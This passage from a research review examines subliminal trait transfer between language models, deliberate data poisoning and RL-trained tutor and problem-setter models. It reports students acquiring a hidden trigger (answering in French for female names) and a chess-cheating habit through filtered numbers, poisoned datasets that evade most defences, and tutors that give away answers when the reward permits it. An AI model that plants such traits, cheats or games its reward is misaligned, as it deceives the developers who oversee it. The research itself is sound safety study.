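If ε is 1 and the student moves by 0.2, with only 0.06 of that in the teacher's direction, its squared distance from the teacher changes by 0.04 − 0.12 = −0.08. The student ends up closer to the teacher even though most of its movement was in other directions. A student with a different base model starts somewhere else, so there is no reason to expect its movement to bring it closer.

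A single steering vector doesn't seem to account for everything students acquire. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher on 50,000 examples of an arbitrary mathematical function with four inputs and four outputs. They then had the teacher continue lists of words and answer ordinary questions, and removed all digits and task-related words from its responses. The predictions of a student trained on the filtered text explained 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula.

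A steering vector optimised directly for the task matched the student on similar inputs (39%), but on inputs outside the original range it scored 11% to the student's 29%. The student had apparently learned more than a single direction. But this result required training on the teacher's probabilities. A student that saw only the teacher's text learned to answer in the right format but learned nothing about the function.

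### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues concluded that hidden trait transmission is a by-product of one training method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. Instead of changing every entry in a large table of parameters W₀, LoRA leaves the table alone and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here α sets the size of the change, and the rank r is the width of the thin tables. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries, but at rank 8 the two thin tables have 64,000 in total. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect was usually strongest at intermediate ranks and absent under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters.

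The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. The rows of the table give the prompt that students saw while training on the wolf teacher's numbers, and the columns give the prompt during testing. Each entry is the percentage of answers that mentioned a wolf. All students had rank 32.

| Prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
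|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

A student trained under the ChatGPT prompt named the wolf almost every time under that prompt and almost never under Qwen's. In a related test with cats and eagles, the researchers switched on what the student had learned only at the word "Qwen" in its prompt, and most of the preference remained. When they switched it on everywhere except that word, the preference disappeared. The student's preference had come to depend on part of its ordinary prompt.

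The claim about LoRA has not held up. In April, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) had already reported transfer under full fine-tuning in *Subliminal Steering*. They gave the teacher its trait with a steering vector instead of a prompt, which produced a stronger effect. The effect appeared even in Llama and Phi models, where prompting the teacher had barely worked. It also appeared with plain gradient descent, a simple training algorithm that Blank and colleagues had thought insufficient.

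In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues found the same with ordinary prompted teachers and explained much of the disagreement. Nief and colleagues had trained students of every rank at the same learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, but low ranks need a higher rate. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily up to rank 256. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a cat prompt, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

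Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly when it used 500,000 different sequences. Training for longer on the same examples did not make up for having fewer of them. Students with higher ranks showed less of the preference after 40 passes over 10,000 sequences than after two passes over 25,800.

Using a low rank is one form of regularisation, which means limiting how freely a model can fit its training data. Feng and colleagues also tried penalising large changes to the parameters, as developers often do to keep fine-tuning from altering a model too much. With a suitable penalty, a rank-256 student acquired about as much of the preference as an unpenalised rank-8 student, or more.

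They propose that a student with great freedom and few examples can memorise the sequences. A restricted student, or one with too many examples to memorise, has to find a simpler pattern that accounts for them all, and the teacher's preference is one. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence on rank, penalties and the amount of data. Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that brought out the preference most strongly, so the percentages show how much can pass on rather than what a typical developer should expect.

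Feng and colleagues' work doesn't contradict Nief and colleagues' other finding. Feng and colleagues tested their students under the same default prompt used in training, so their results don't show whether the preference would survive a different one. The effect therefore seems less fragile in training than Nief and colleagues thought, but a student may still show it only in contexts like those it was trained in. This limit isn't very reassuring, because developers often fine-tune with LoRA and often leave a default prompt in place.

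### Other kinds of data and other traits

A preference can also pass through paraphrased sentences, a more usual kind of training data than number sequences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt saying that it loved a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects other than animals. A second model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. When the prompt was about dolphins, copies of GPT-4.1 nano trained on the paraphrases named the dolphin 19.1 percentage points more often than copies trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the prompt. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

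The preference passed even through sentences hostile to dolphins. When the teacher with the dolphin prompt paraphrased statements such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures", its students named the dolphin 18.1 points more often than the control students did. Paraphrases of the same sentences by an unprompted teacher made no significant difference, so frequent mentions of dolphins were not enough to explain the effect. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes these results hard to compare with those on LoRA.

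Hatami and colleagues extended the experiment to models that process images as well as text. They fine-tuned one teacher to choose pictures of a particular animal and a control teacher to choose that animal half the time. Both teachers then counted geometric shapes in the same images and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. The researchers kept an image only if both teachers had answered correctly, so the two training sets differed only in the numbers the teachers had picked. Students of the biased teacher chose its animal up to about 10 points more often than students of the control teacher did.

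Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a trait over ten generations. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy on numbers the first copy generated, then trained each later generation on numbers from the one before. Owls appeared in all of the first teachers' answers to questions about choosing an animal, in 55.6% of the first students' answers and in 21.1% of the tenth generation's. Without fine-tuning, Qwen never mentioned an owl in 300 answers. These figures come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because most of the first teacher's output passed the filter, so they don't describe a typical chain.

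When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, as Nief and colleagues' results would suggest. But the students still had the trait. Their activations were still shifted toward the original teachers', and when the researchers added this shift to an untrained Qwen, again with no system prompt, owls appeared in 18.9% of its answers.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more worrying traits can pass on too. They trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that saw only the teacher's numbers gave French answers to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names, so it had partly learned both the behaviour and its trigger. They steered another teacher to cheat in a game against a chess program, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Its students, which had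 also seen only numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before training and at most 7.3% for the control students.

In all these studies, teacher and student had the same base model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) give the clearest reports of transfer between model families in *Phantom Transfer*, where they passed preferences from Google's Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1, among others. Their data was ordinary questions and answers, which may have been related to the trait. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work showing that the data keeps subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models can often identify by reading it. For example, one of the filters in the original study removed a pro-British model's list of things people forget for a party, which included "bin liners". A student from any family could learn from such wording, so this is probably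 a different mechanism from the one that transfers traits through numbers.

### Whether the teacher is teaching

These experiments are strong evidence that students learn from their teachers' outputs, but they compare a teacher that has a trait with one that lacks it. Testing for teaching would require comparing how the same teacher behaves with and without a student.

Hu and colleagues' formal description shows what is missing. They write the teacher's answer y as a random draw,

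y ~ p(· | x, s*)

where x is the question and s* is the teacher's system prompt. If neither mentions a student, the first criterion fails for the same reason as in ordinary distillation, and there is no change in behaviour whose cost an experimenter could measure.

The evidence on function also suggests that the transfer of traits is a by-product. Nobody rewarded these teachers for what their students later preferred. Blank and colleagues found that students acquire random steering vectors, which carry no trait to pass on, as readily as meaningful ones. Hu and colleagues could recover a teacher's trait from some datasets even when students trained on them failed to acquire it. The information is present whether or not any learner can use it, as it is in an adult bird's song.

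Students also often learn something other than the teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 favourite colours, cities or animals and measured how much more likely every possible answer became in its student. In 75.3% of 900 evaluations, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". If the gains had been random, another answer would have come first about 97% of the time, so the teacher's own trait does have an advantage. The imprecision is only weak evidence about function, because evolved teaching is also imprecise. Still, it is easier to explain as spillover than as an attempt to pass on one colour.

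Nief and colleagues and Gisler and colleagues both told the teacher to "imbue your answers with your love for the animal", but this doesn't show that the teacher was deliberately passing on its preference. The instruction concerns the content of the answers, just as a director who tells an actor to play a scene sadly isn't asking the actor to teach the audience sadness. It would apply equally if the answers were going to a customer or being discarded.

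The instruction could still make the signal stronger, for instance if the model chose numbers it associates with the animal, but it isn't necessary. Vo and colleagues, Hatami and colleagues and, in several experiments, Dubiński and colleagues used fine-tuned teachers that had no such instruction. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the teacher was fine-tuned only on counting letters. Students trained on its answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, while a control student trained on the original model's answers didn't improve.

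Feng and colleagues also tested logit-linear selection, in which researchers start with pairs of existing answers and keep those where a system prompt most increases the teacher's preference for the better-rated answer. Students trained on the selected pairs can acquire the trait in the prompt. The selection depends on the teacher's probabilities, but the teacher doesn't have to write anything, and only the people who choose the pairs do anything for the student's sake.

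Two of the teachers that Vo and colleagues fine-tuned with other LoRA settings mentioned owls in 72% to 83% of their answers to the number task, and the filter removed those answers. These teachers seem to mention owls wherever they can, and the filter leaves only the faintest traces. A model trying to slip a preference past the filter would not mention owls so openly.

### Telling the teacher about a student

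None of these studies compares teachers told that a student will train on their output with teachers told that nobody will. The experiment would need only small changes to the existing set-up. Researchers would give a teacher with an owl prompt one added sentence, stating either that a new model will train on its number sequences or that a program will delete them unread. They would keep everything else the same and train students on both sets of sequences.

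The added sentence could change the numbers for reasons unrelated to owls, so the experiment also needs neutral teachers that see the same two sentences. The effect of announcing a student is then

(owl teacher − neutral teacher, student announced) − (owl teacher − neutral teacher, nobody announced)

where each term is the percentage of the resulting students' answers that name an owl. In an invented example, students of the owl teacher name an owl 46% of the time if the researchers announced a student and 40% if they announced nobody, which looks like an effect of 6 points. If the figures for the neutral teacher are 14% and 10%, the true effect is only 32 − 30 = 2 points.

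An effect that small would be hard to detect. Nief and colleagues found that results vary much more between datasets from the same teacher than between training runs on the same dataset. If the standard deviation between datasets were 10 points, the result would have a standard error of about 8 points with six datasets in each of the four conditions. Researchers would need many new datasets, since repeated training on old ones would help much less. They would also have to give every student the same number of examples, because an added sentence might change how many answers pass the filter.

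A test that takes less compute can be run on the numbers before training any student. Hu and colleagues' result suggests a way to measure how clearly a set of sequences indicates the owl prompt: compare how well the model predicts them with that prompt and with its default one. In their experiments, the average loss was 0.410 with the teacher's own prompt and 0.516 with the default, a gap of 0.106. Ho and colleagues found that people who are showing something favour actions that make it easier to infer. If the teacher did the same for a student, the gap should be wider in the runs that announced a student.

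Further runs could tell the teacher that the sequences are for a statistician to read, or for a student that already prefers owls. This would check whether the teacher responds to naive learners in particular.

Researchers should also run the whole experiment with and without the instruction to "imbue" the answers. If announcing a student strengthened the signal only with the instruction, the teacher might just be following the instruction more thoroughly. If it strengthened the signal without the instruction, the model would meet the first criterion, and its behaviour would be worth examining for cost and function. If the announcement had no effect, passive leakage would better describe what the tested models do. But a negative result from a model the size of Qwen2.5-7B would be weak evidence about far more capable models, which may be better at working out what a student would learn from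 them.

### Data poisoned on purpose

A person can also use a model to produce data that will secretly change other models. This is a form of data poisoning, and Draganov and colleagues studied it to find out whether developers could stop it by inspecting or altering their data. They produced datasets that favoured Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom without openly mentioning them, and tested 11 defences. (One of these only removed a random tenth of the examples, as a control.)

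The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target when asked for its favourite religion, country or similar, after training on data put through four of the treatments. Training on clean data left the rates near zero.

| Target | Random tenth removed | Filtered by a model that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased | Filtered by a classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
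| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

The model given a full description of the attack, including its target, flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The classifier had the unrealistic advantage of training on examples of the actual poison, but it blocked the attack completely for only one of the four targets, Stalin. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from paraphrasing marginal. That seems too pessimistic, since the rate for Reagan fell from 78% to 24%, but a developer would hardly be satisfied with 24%. Filtering can't be the only protection, and Draganov and colleagues recommend also testing models after training.

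In the terms of machine teaching, a poisoner is a teacher, like the attacker who corrupts a spam filter.

The model that writes the data is the poisoner's tool, since it would produce the same kind of text from the same prompt if the poisoner only wanted to read it. Someone who finds such a dataset can't tell from the answers alone whether its maker meant to change another model. They would need the prompts or other records of how the dataset was made.

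GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset. Draganov and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently well-aligned model may refuse to adopt such a persona whatever its system prompt says. If so, GPT-4.1 was reacting to the persona, and would presumably have done the same even if no student were going to train on the data.

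## A tutor model rewarded for its student's improvement

In *SHERPA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to tutor a weaker one in mathematics and rewarded it for the student's improvement. In the experiments on distillation and hidden traits, no teacher's reward depended on how much its student learned. The case for calling the SHERPA tutor a teacher is therefore much stronger than the case for a fixed model whose answers happen to end up in a training set.

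### How Sherpa works

The tutor is a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters), and the student is a copy of Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion). The tutor first solves a problem privately and keeps its solution for reference. It then talks with the student for up to ten turns. Finally, the student tries to solve the same problem with the conversation still in its input.

The student makes eight attempts after the tutoring and eight without it, and the reward is the difference between the two success rates. A student that succeeds three times out of eight unaided and six times out of eight after tutoring earns the tutor 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375. Formally, training maximises the average of

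p(x, z, C_H) − p(x, z, C_0)

where p is the probability that the student solves problem x, z is the kind of student, C_H is the conversation as the student has it after H turns, and C_0 is an empty conversation. The student's parameters never change, so the second term is a fixed number for each problem. Subtracting it turns the reward into a measure of improvement, but doesn't affect which conversation is best.

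Xu and colleagues wanted the tutor to adapt to students with different needs, but found that language models don't naturally differ in their needs. Student models from three families all benefited from much the same teaching strategies. Prompting a student to want one kind of help didn't work well, because the student usually carried on with the problem even when it got another kind.

They therefore placed two gates between tutor and student, each run by a language model that reads the tutor's message. The guidance gate blocks a message that contains the final answer, or a sum that works out to it, but lets intermediate steps through. The adaptive gate blocks help of the wrong kind for that student. One kind of student has no preference and therefore no adaptive gate. Each of the other six accepts only one form of help:

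- attempt diagnosis, in which the tutor points out what is right or wrong in the student's last attempt;
- subgoal decomposition, in which the tutor names the current subgoal and explains how it helps;
- contrastive comparison, in which the tutor compares two plausible options for a step;
- causal justification, in which the tutor explains why a step is valid;
- step demonstration, in which the tutor carries out exactly one step and stops;
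- independent verification, in which the tutor checks a result by another route.

The student model never sees a blocked message. The tutor gets a scripted complaint instead, such as "I need the roadmap, not just the next operation", and can try again. When the algorithm adjusts the tutor, it credits the student's improvement only to messages that passed both gates.

### Results

Xu and colleagues started from a standard collection of competition problems and removed those that the tutor couldn't solve or that the student could already solve. This left 759 problems for training and 528 for testing. The student solved 36% of the test problems without help. The table gives its success rate after tutoring.

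| Tutor | Students with no preference | The four kinds used in training | The three unseen kinds | All seven kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.2% | 49.1% | 47.9% | 48.6% |
| Trained on students with no preference | 63.1% | 54.8% | 48.3% | 52.0% |
| Trained on students who want subgoals | 78.7% | 74.5% | 59.9% | 68.2% |
| Trained on four kinds of student | 76.2% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 69.0% |

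The four kinds of student are those with no preference and those with a preference for attempt diagnosis, subgoals or comparisons. Three training runs averaged 68.9%, which supports the result in the last row. The same tutor also helped a student from another model family, Llama-3.1-8B, whose success rate was 53.5% with the trained tutor and 37.5% with the untrained one.

Xu and colleagues credit the variety of students for the jump from 52.0% to 69.0%, but the table only partly supports this. A tutor trained only on students with a preference for subgoals did almost as well overall. Even students with no preference gained far more from that tutor than from the one trained on students like themselves. As Xu and colleagues suggest, naming subgoals seems to help this small model whatever its preference. Variety helped mainly with unseen kinds of student, where the score was 65.1% instead of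 59.9%.

The improvement on unseen kinds of student was also uneven. Training raised the score from 54.4% to 77.1% for students who want causal justification, but only from 47.8% to 51.8% for those who want one step demonstrated. Only 21.3% of the trained tutor's messages to these latter students passed the gates, compared with 25.7% of the untrained tutor's. The trained tutor was therefore slightly worse at giving them what they wanted, so the small gain must have come from better help in the messages that passed.

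### A student that says what it needs

Sherpa includes a built-in comparison for the first criterion. Before each conversation, the tutor writes a solution that no student will read, and during the conversation it writes about the same problem for a student. The two texts will differ partly because the developers instruct the tutor to infer the student's needs and adapt to them. But the untrained tutor had essentially the same instructions, and only 44.6% of its messages passed both gates, compared with 57.4% for the tutor trained on four kinds of student. Training therefore made the tutor more responsive to its students than the instructions alone did.

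The scripted complaints make this adaptation much easier than it would be with a real student. A student that wants comparisons may tell the tutor "Show me two plausible choices here", and the tutor can comply without working out what the student has failed to understand. Meerkat pups give adults much less information, since their calls change with age but don't specify that they need a scorpion without a sting.

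A harder test would give the trained tutor complaints that reveal nothing, such as "I am still stuck. Please try again." Xu and colleagues already wrote such complaints to study the simulated students, but used them only with tutors instructed to stick to one strategy. If the trained tutor could still find the right kind of help, it would be inferring the student's need instead of following a request.

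The student's needs are also artificial. A student assigned a need for comparisons would learn just as readily from other help, but the gate withholds it. The tutor may therefore have learned partly to give help that the gate's language model accepts. The developers' ideas about good teaching still shape the training through the gates, although the reward depends only on the student's success.

Xu and colleagues also asked 96 high-school teachers to compare replies from the trained and untrained tutors. Excluding ties, the teachers preferred the trained tutor's replies in 79.6% of judgments. This is evidence that the replies look like good teaching. However, each student had just stated what kind of help they wanted, and nobody measured whether any student learned from the replies.

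The choice of simulated student can make a tutor worse. *StudentSim* (2026) compares chess tutors that had the same starting point and training method but different simulated students. Competitive players rated the advice of a tutor rewarded by a model specially trained to simulate students above that of a tutor with no reinforcement learning. The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student gave less accurate advice than the tutor with no reinforcement learning.

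### Whether the student has learned

Sherpa's student solves more problems after tutoring, but its parameters don't change. If someone deleted the conversation and asked again, its success rate would return to 36%. Researchers who studied tandem running had to show that a follower could later find the way without its leader. Sherpa includes no equivalent test, since its student answers the same question it has just discussed while the tutor's explanation is still in its context.

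The improvement still has some value. Biologists set no minimum time for which a pupil must remember a lesson, and a model can use a conversation for as long as it stays in its input. The more serious problem is that Sherpa's test can't distinguish a student that has understood an explanation from one that is copying most of it. The guidance gate blocks only the final answer, so for a student with no preference, a message that works through everything but the last line would pass.

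The conversations are also short. The trained tutor gets about 1.4 messages through the gates per conversation, and the student's success rate rises by an average of 24.7 percentage points after the first one, out of a total rise of 33.1. Because most of the benefit comes from one good message, Sherpa looks less like a course of lessons than its ten-turn limit suggests.

The experiment lacks a control in which the student only reads the tutor's ordinary solution. Adding one would take almost no extra work, because the tutor already writes a solution before every conversation. Researchers would delete the final answer, give the rest to a fresh copy of the student and test it on the problem. If this student scored 60%, tutoring would account for only 9 of the 33 points. It might even beat the tutored student, which would show that a student can score well on the test by having the solution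 at hand. The untrained tutor can't serve as this control because the gates blocked more than half of its messages to the student.

Copying is a less plausible explanation when the tutor is the weaker model. In *WST*, Ge, Li and Huang (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write instructions for a 7-billion-parameter model that was much better at mathematics. As in Sherpa, the reward was the student's score with the instructions minus its average score without them, and the student's parameters stayed fixed. Ge and colleagues report a relative improvement of 98% on one set of problems. The small model's instructions had not helped before training, and instructions from the more capable GPT-4o-mini slightly lowered scores on another set.

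The larger model is very unlikely to have improved by copying solutions worse than its own. But the instructions may have served as a reminder to use methods it already knew, and the instructions do not carry over to the next question. The results therefore show that training can make one model more helpful to another, but not that the other model learned anything lasting.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) introduces a stricter test for a tutor called Eduardo. After the conversation, the student gets a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story. The researchers replace everything the tutor wrote with "(hidden)", so the student can consult only what it wrote itself. The tutor therefore gains little by dictating a solution, because the student can't see that message during the test.

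But such a test doesn't stop a tutor from giving answers away. Eduardo's training also withholds the reward if the tutor makes a factual error or hands over the solution. When Macina and colleagues removed these two conditions from a 4-billion-parameter version, the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution rose from 31% to 61%. The student's gain on the new problems barely changed, falling from 25% to 23% of the possible improvement. Giving away the answer no longer raised the tutor's score, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it.

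Other tutors, which gave away the solution in 83% to 93% of conversations, still produced gains of 13% to 14%. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts. This suggests a second control in which a student works on the practice problem without a tutor and then takes the same test.

Eduardo's student, too, has fixed parameters and would forget everything if its notes disappeared. This gap is common in research on AI tutors, including those for people. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined about 88 studies and found that 77 judged the quality of the tutoring, while 34 measured an outcome for the learner or the task. Evidence that learners could apply a lesson to new problems or remember it later was especially limited.

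### Whether a rewarded tutor bears a cost

Sherpa's tutor seems to fail the cost criterion, because it collects a reward as soon as the student has taken the test. But the reward depends on the student's progress, as an adult meerkat's later benefit does when its pups become independent sooner, so it doesn't count against the tutor. (The reward's only other components are penalties for badly formatted and repeated messages.)

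It is harder to find anything the tutor gives up. A meerkat teaching a pup gives up a scorpion it could have eaten, but Sherpa's tutor has no other task to neglect. It can use all ten turns without losing any reward, and the developers pay for the computation.

Eduardo's reward includes a penalty for length. Training multiplies the student's gain by a factor that shrinks as the tutor's messages and private reasoning get longer. With a gain of 0.30 and a factor of 0.8, for example, the tutor receives 0.24. Long-winded teaching therefore earns less for the same gain, but the tutor doesn't sacrifice reward by teaching, because it has no better way to earn reward than by helping the student.

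The lack of a cost is only weak evidence against teaching in these systems, because their training rewards are direct evidence of function. Adding penalties for blocked messages to Sherpa's reward didn't help, and a penalty of 0.5 cut the students' success rate from 69.0% to 57.5%. The training seems to work because it rewards the student's improvement, so the function condition is much better supported than the cost criterion.

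Researchers could make the tutor give up reward when it helps by letting it use each turn either to help the student or to solve another problem for reward. If the student's gain counted half as much as the tutor's own, the tutor should help only when half the student's gain exceeds the reward it gives up. This is Hamilton's rule, with the weight on the student's gain in place of relatedness. The tutor should also not help a student who can already solve the problem. Xu and colleagues couldn't observe this because they had removed the problems that students could solve unaided.

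The timing of the benefit also affects which kinds of teaching can develop. Adult meerkats give young pups live prey that the pups often lose, and the benefit comes weeks later. Eduardo's reward arrives after a single problem. During training, its tutor more than doubled how often it asked students to justify their reasoning, but it stopped assigning independent work. Macina and colleagues explain that withdrawing support helps students over several problems, which the reward doesn't cover. A reward for what the student can do a week later might preserve this part of teaching, though it would be slower and harder to train with.

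### Lessons that stay with the student

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a tutor to write explanations and then trained students on them, so the students' parameters did change. The tutor, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, sees both a problem and its solution and has to explain how to get from one to the other. Its reward is

r_SS − λ · r_KL

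where r_SS measures how probable a fixed student finds the correct solution after reading the explanation. An explanation could raise this simply by repeating the solution, so r_KL measures how far the tutor's probabilities for each piece of the explanation differ from those of a student that has seen only the problem. The number λ, set to 3, determines how heavily this difference counts. The tutor does best by writing steps that lead to the solution and that the student would find reasonable without knowing the solution in advance.

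Cetin and colleagues compared these explanations with edited reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, a model nearly a hundred times larger. They kept the problems, solutions and student training settings the same, and tested the students on other mathematics and science problems.

| What the student trained on | 1,000 examples | About 17,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Edited reasoning from R1 | 42.4% | 46.6% |
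| The 7-billion-parameter tutor's explanations | 47.4% | 49.5% |

The student scored 39.2% before this training. Its improvement carried over to new problems that it attempted without seeing an explanation, which is better evidence of learning than anything in Sherpa. The comparison is close to the matched-student control, although the ordinary work came from a different model. Cetin and colleagues also used the tutor, before its reinforcement learning, to generate 16 explanations of every problem. They ranked the explanations by reward and trained a separate student on each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations generally did better (a correlation of over 0.89), so the reward tracks what helps a student learn, even though it is calculated without training one.

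This tutor writes its explanations without seeing any student's replies, so it adapted to the student only during its own training. Sherpa's tutor, by contrast, adapts to replies but produces no lasting change in the student.

*RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) calculates the reward after the student has stored the lesson. The teacher reads a document and answers dozens of questions about it. A small LoRA is then trained on these answers and serves as the student's memory of the document. The student has to answer a different question from this memory, without seeing the document or the teacher's answers. The teacher produces four sets of answers for each document, and each set is used to create a separate memory. Training reinforces the sets that enable the student to answer best.

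Yan and colleagues also trained the student to make better use of its memories, but they tested the trained teacher with an untrained student too. In that test the documents, the questions and the student are the same and only the teacher's answers differ, which is almost exactly the matched comparison that Sherpa lacks. The scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the student's answers overlap with the correct ones.

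| What the untrained student has | Datasets like those in training | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| A memory made from the untrained teacher's answers | 23.4 | 30.1 |
| A memory made from the trained teacher's answers | 40.4 | 48.0 |
| The whole document in view | 46.7 | 42.5 |

On the other datasets, the untrained teacher's answers add 18.5 points over having nothing, and training the teacher adds another 17.9. This extra gain meets the third criterion because the student no longer has the lesson when it answers.

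Surprisingly, though, a student with a memory can outscore one with the document in front of it. One likely reason is that Yan and colleagues cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. The teacher's average reward started well below zero, and since an ordinary wrong answer scores zero, many responses must have failed to finish. The teacher may therefore have learned partly to be brief, and its students may have learned this from it. That would still help the students, but it is different from learning what the document says.

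RoDeL's teacher passes on facts about one document at a time, which Leadbeater and colleagues would call telling. The student keeps each document in a separate memory, which it can use only if the system attaches it. In a test on research papers, a search program found the right memory for only 32% of questions, and the student's score fell from 41.3 to 24.1. The teacher also doesn't decide what to cover, because an untrained model writes all the questions from the document beforehand.

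## Models that set practice problems for other models

Adult meerkats teach pups to kill scorpions by giving them scorpions to practise on, in a condition suited to the pups' age. AI developers now do something similar by having one language model write problems for another to train on. The model that writes the problems, called the setter, acts as the teacher, and the model that trains on them, called the solver, acts as the student. A setter doesn't have to explain anything, and some setters can't solve the problems they are preparing the solver for.

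### Why difficulty matters

In reinforcement learning, a solver usually attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts, earning 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four attempts succeed, the average is 0.5, so the algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the solver learns nothing from that problem. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that most existing methods have this limitation.

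The variance of the rewards is p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate. It is 0.25 when the solver succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and zero when it always or never succeeds. Many setters therefore aim for a success rate of about 50%. But the variance only measures how much the attempts differ in reward, so a problem can produce a large adjustment to the solver without making it any better at what the developers care about.

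*Frontier Learning* points out that a fixed collection of problems also becomes less useful as the solver improves, because there are more and more problems it always gets right. A setter can keep producing new ones at the right level.

### Socratic-Zero

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) used three models in *Socratic-Zero*. The solver, with 8 billion parameters, answers problems. A fixed model with 235 billion parameters, which they call the Teacher, marks the solver's answers and writes new problems. The Generator, with 32 billion parameters, learns to write problems like the Teacher's, so that developers don't have to keep running the largest model.

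The process starts with 100 competition problems, and the solver attempts each one eight times. When an attempt fails, the Teacher reads it and writes a revised problem aimed at the same error, along with a solution. The new problem joins the collection for the next round. The solver trains on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, which makes it more likely to write the correct one. If all its own attempts were wrong, a reference solution serves as the correct one, so the solver can still learn from that problem.

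The Generator learns by imitating the Teacher's revisions, and its training weights each new problem by a utility,

U = exp(−(s − μ)² / (2σ²))

where s is the solver's success rate on the problem, μ is the target success rate and σ sets how quickly the utility falls on either side of it. Wang and colleagues set μ to 0.5 and σ to 0.2. A problem that the solver gets right half the time then has a utility of 1. At a success rate of 90%, the exponent is −0.16/0.08 = −2, so the utility is about 0.14. It falls to 0.04 for a problem that the solver always or never solves.

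After three rounds, the solver averaged 56.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks, up from 35.9%. Wang and colleagues compared this with two other ways of generating problems, starting from the same solver. One added a fixed set of synthetic problems and reached 40.7%. The other, LLM2LLM, generated new problems from the solver's failures and reached 40.9%. (The paper's abstract describes the gain of 20.2 points as an improvement over earlier methods, but that is the gain over the starting model. The lead over the other methods is about 15 points.)

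The setter's choice of problems can't explain all of that lead. Wang and colleagues also credit their method of training the solver. The solver also saw solutions from a model about 30 times its size, so part of the lead may come from ordinary distillation.

There is also little evidence that the utility formula helped. When Wang and colleagues gave every problem the same weight, the average score fell only from 35.7% to 35.5%, and it was 35.4% with a formula that favoured the hardest problems. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The Teacher had already aimed each problem at an error the solver had made, which may have left the weighting with little to improve.

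### Regret: the gap between two learners

Socratic-Zero's Generator learns by imitating problems that another model wrote. Other problem-setting models learn by trial and error, so the problems they learn to write depend on what their reward measures.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a setter to build mazes for an agent to navigate. A setter rewarded simply for the agent's failures tends to wall off the goal, and placing obstacles at random rarely produces anything like a maze. Their system, PAIRED, adds a second agent and rewards the setter for the first agent's regret:

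regret = second agent's score − first agent's score

The setter earns nothing from a maze whose goal can't be reached, because both agents score zero, and little from a maze that both solve easily. It earns most from a maze that the second agent can solve and the first can't yet. If quick solutions score higher, it earns most from the easiest such maze, because the second agent will solve it fastest.

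PAIRED's mazes became more complex as the agents improved. Dennis and colleagues then tested the first agent in human-designed mazes it had never seen. It solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents whose setter was rewarded for their failures and 0% for agents trained on random obstacles. It solved another maze in 18% of trials, and the other agents never solved it.

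Regret can still reward the setter for useless problems. PAIRED calculates regret by subtracting the first agent's average score from the second agent's best score. If reaching the goal depends on a coin toss, both agents succeed half the time, but the best of several attempts will usually be a success. The setter therefore receives a reward of about 0.5 for a task from which neither agent can learn anything.

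### Difficulty and uncertainty

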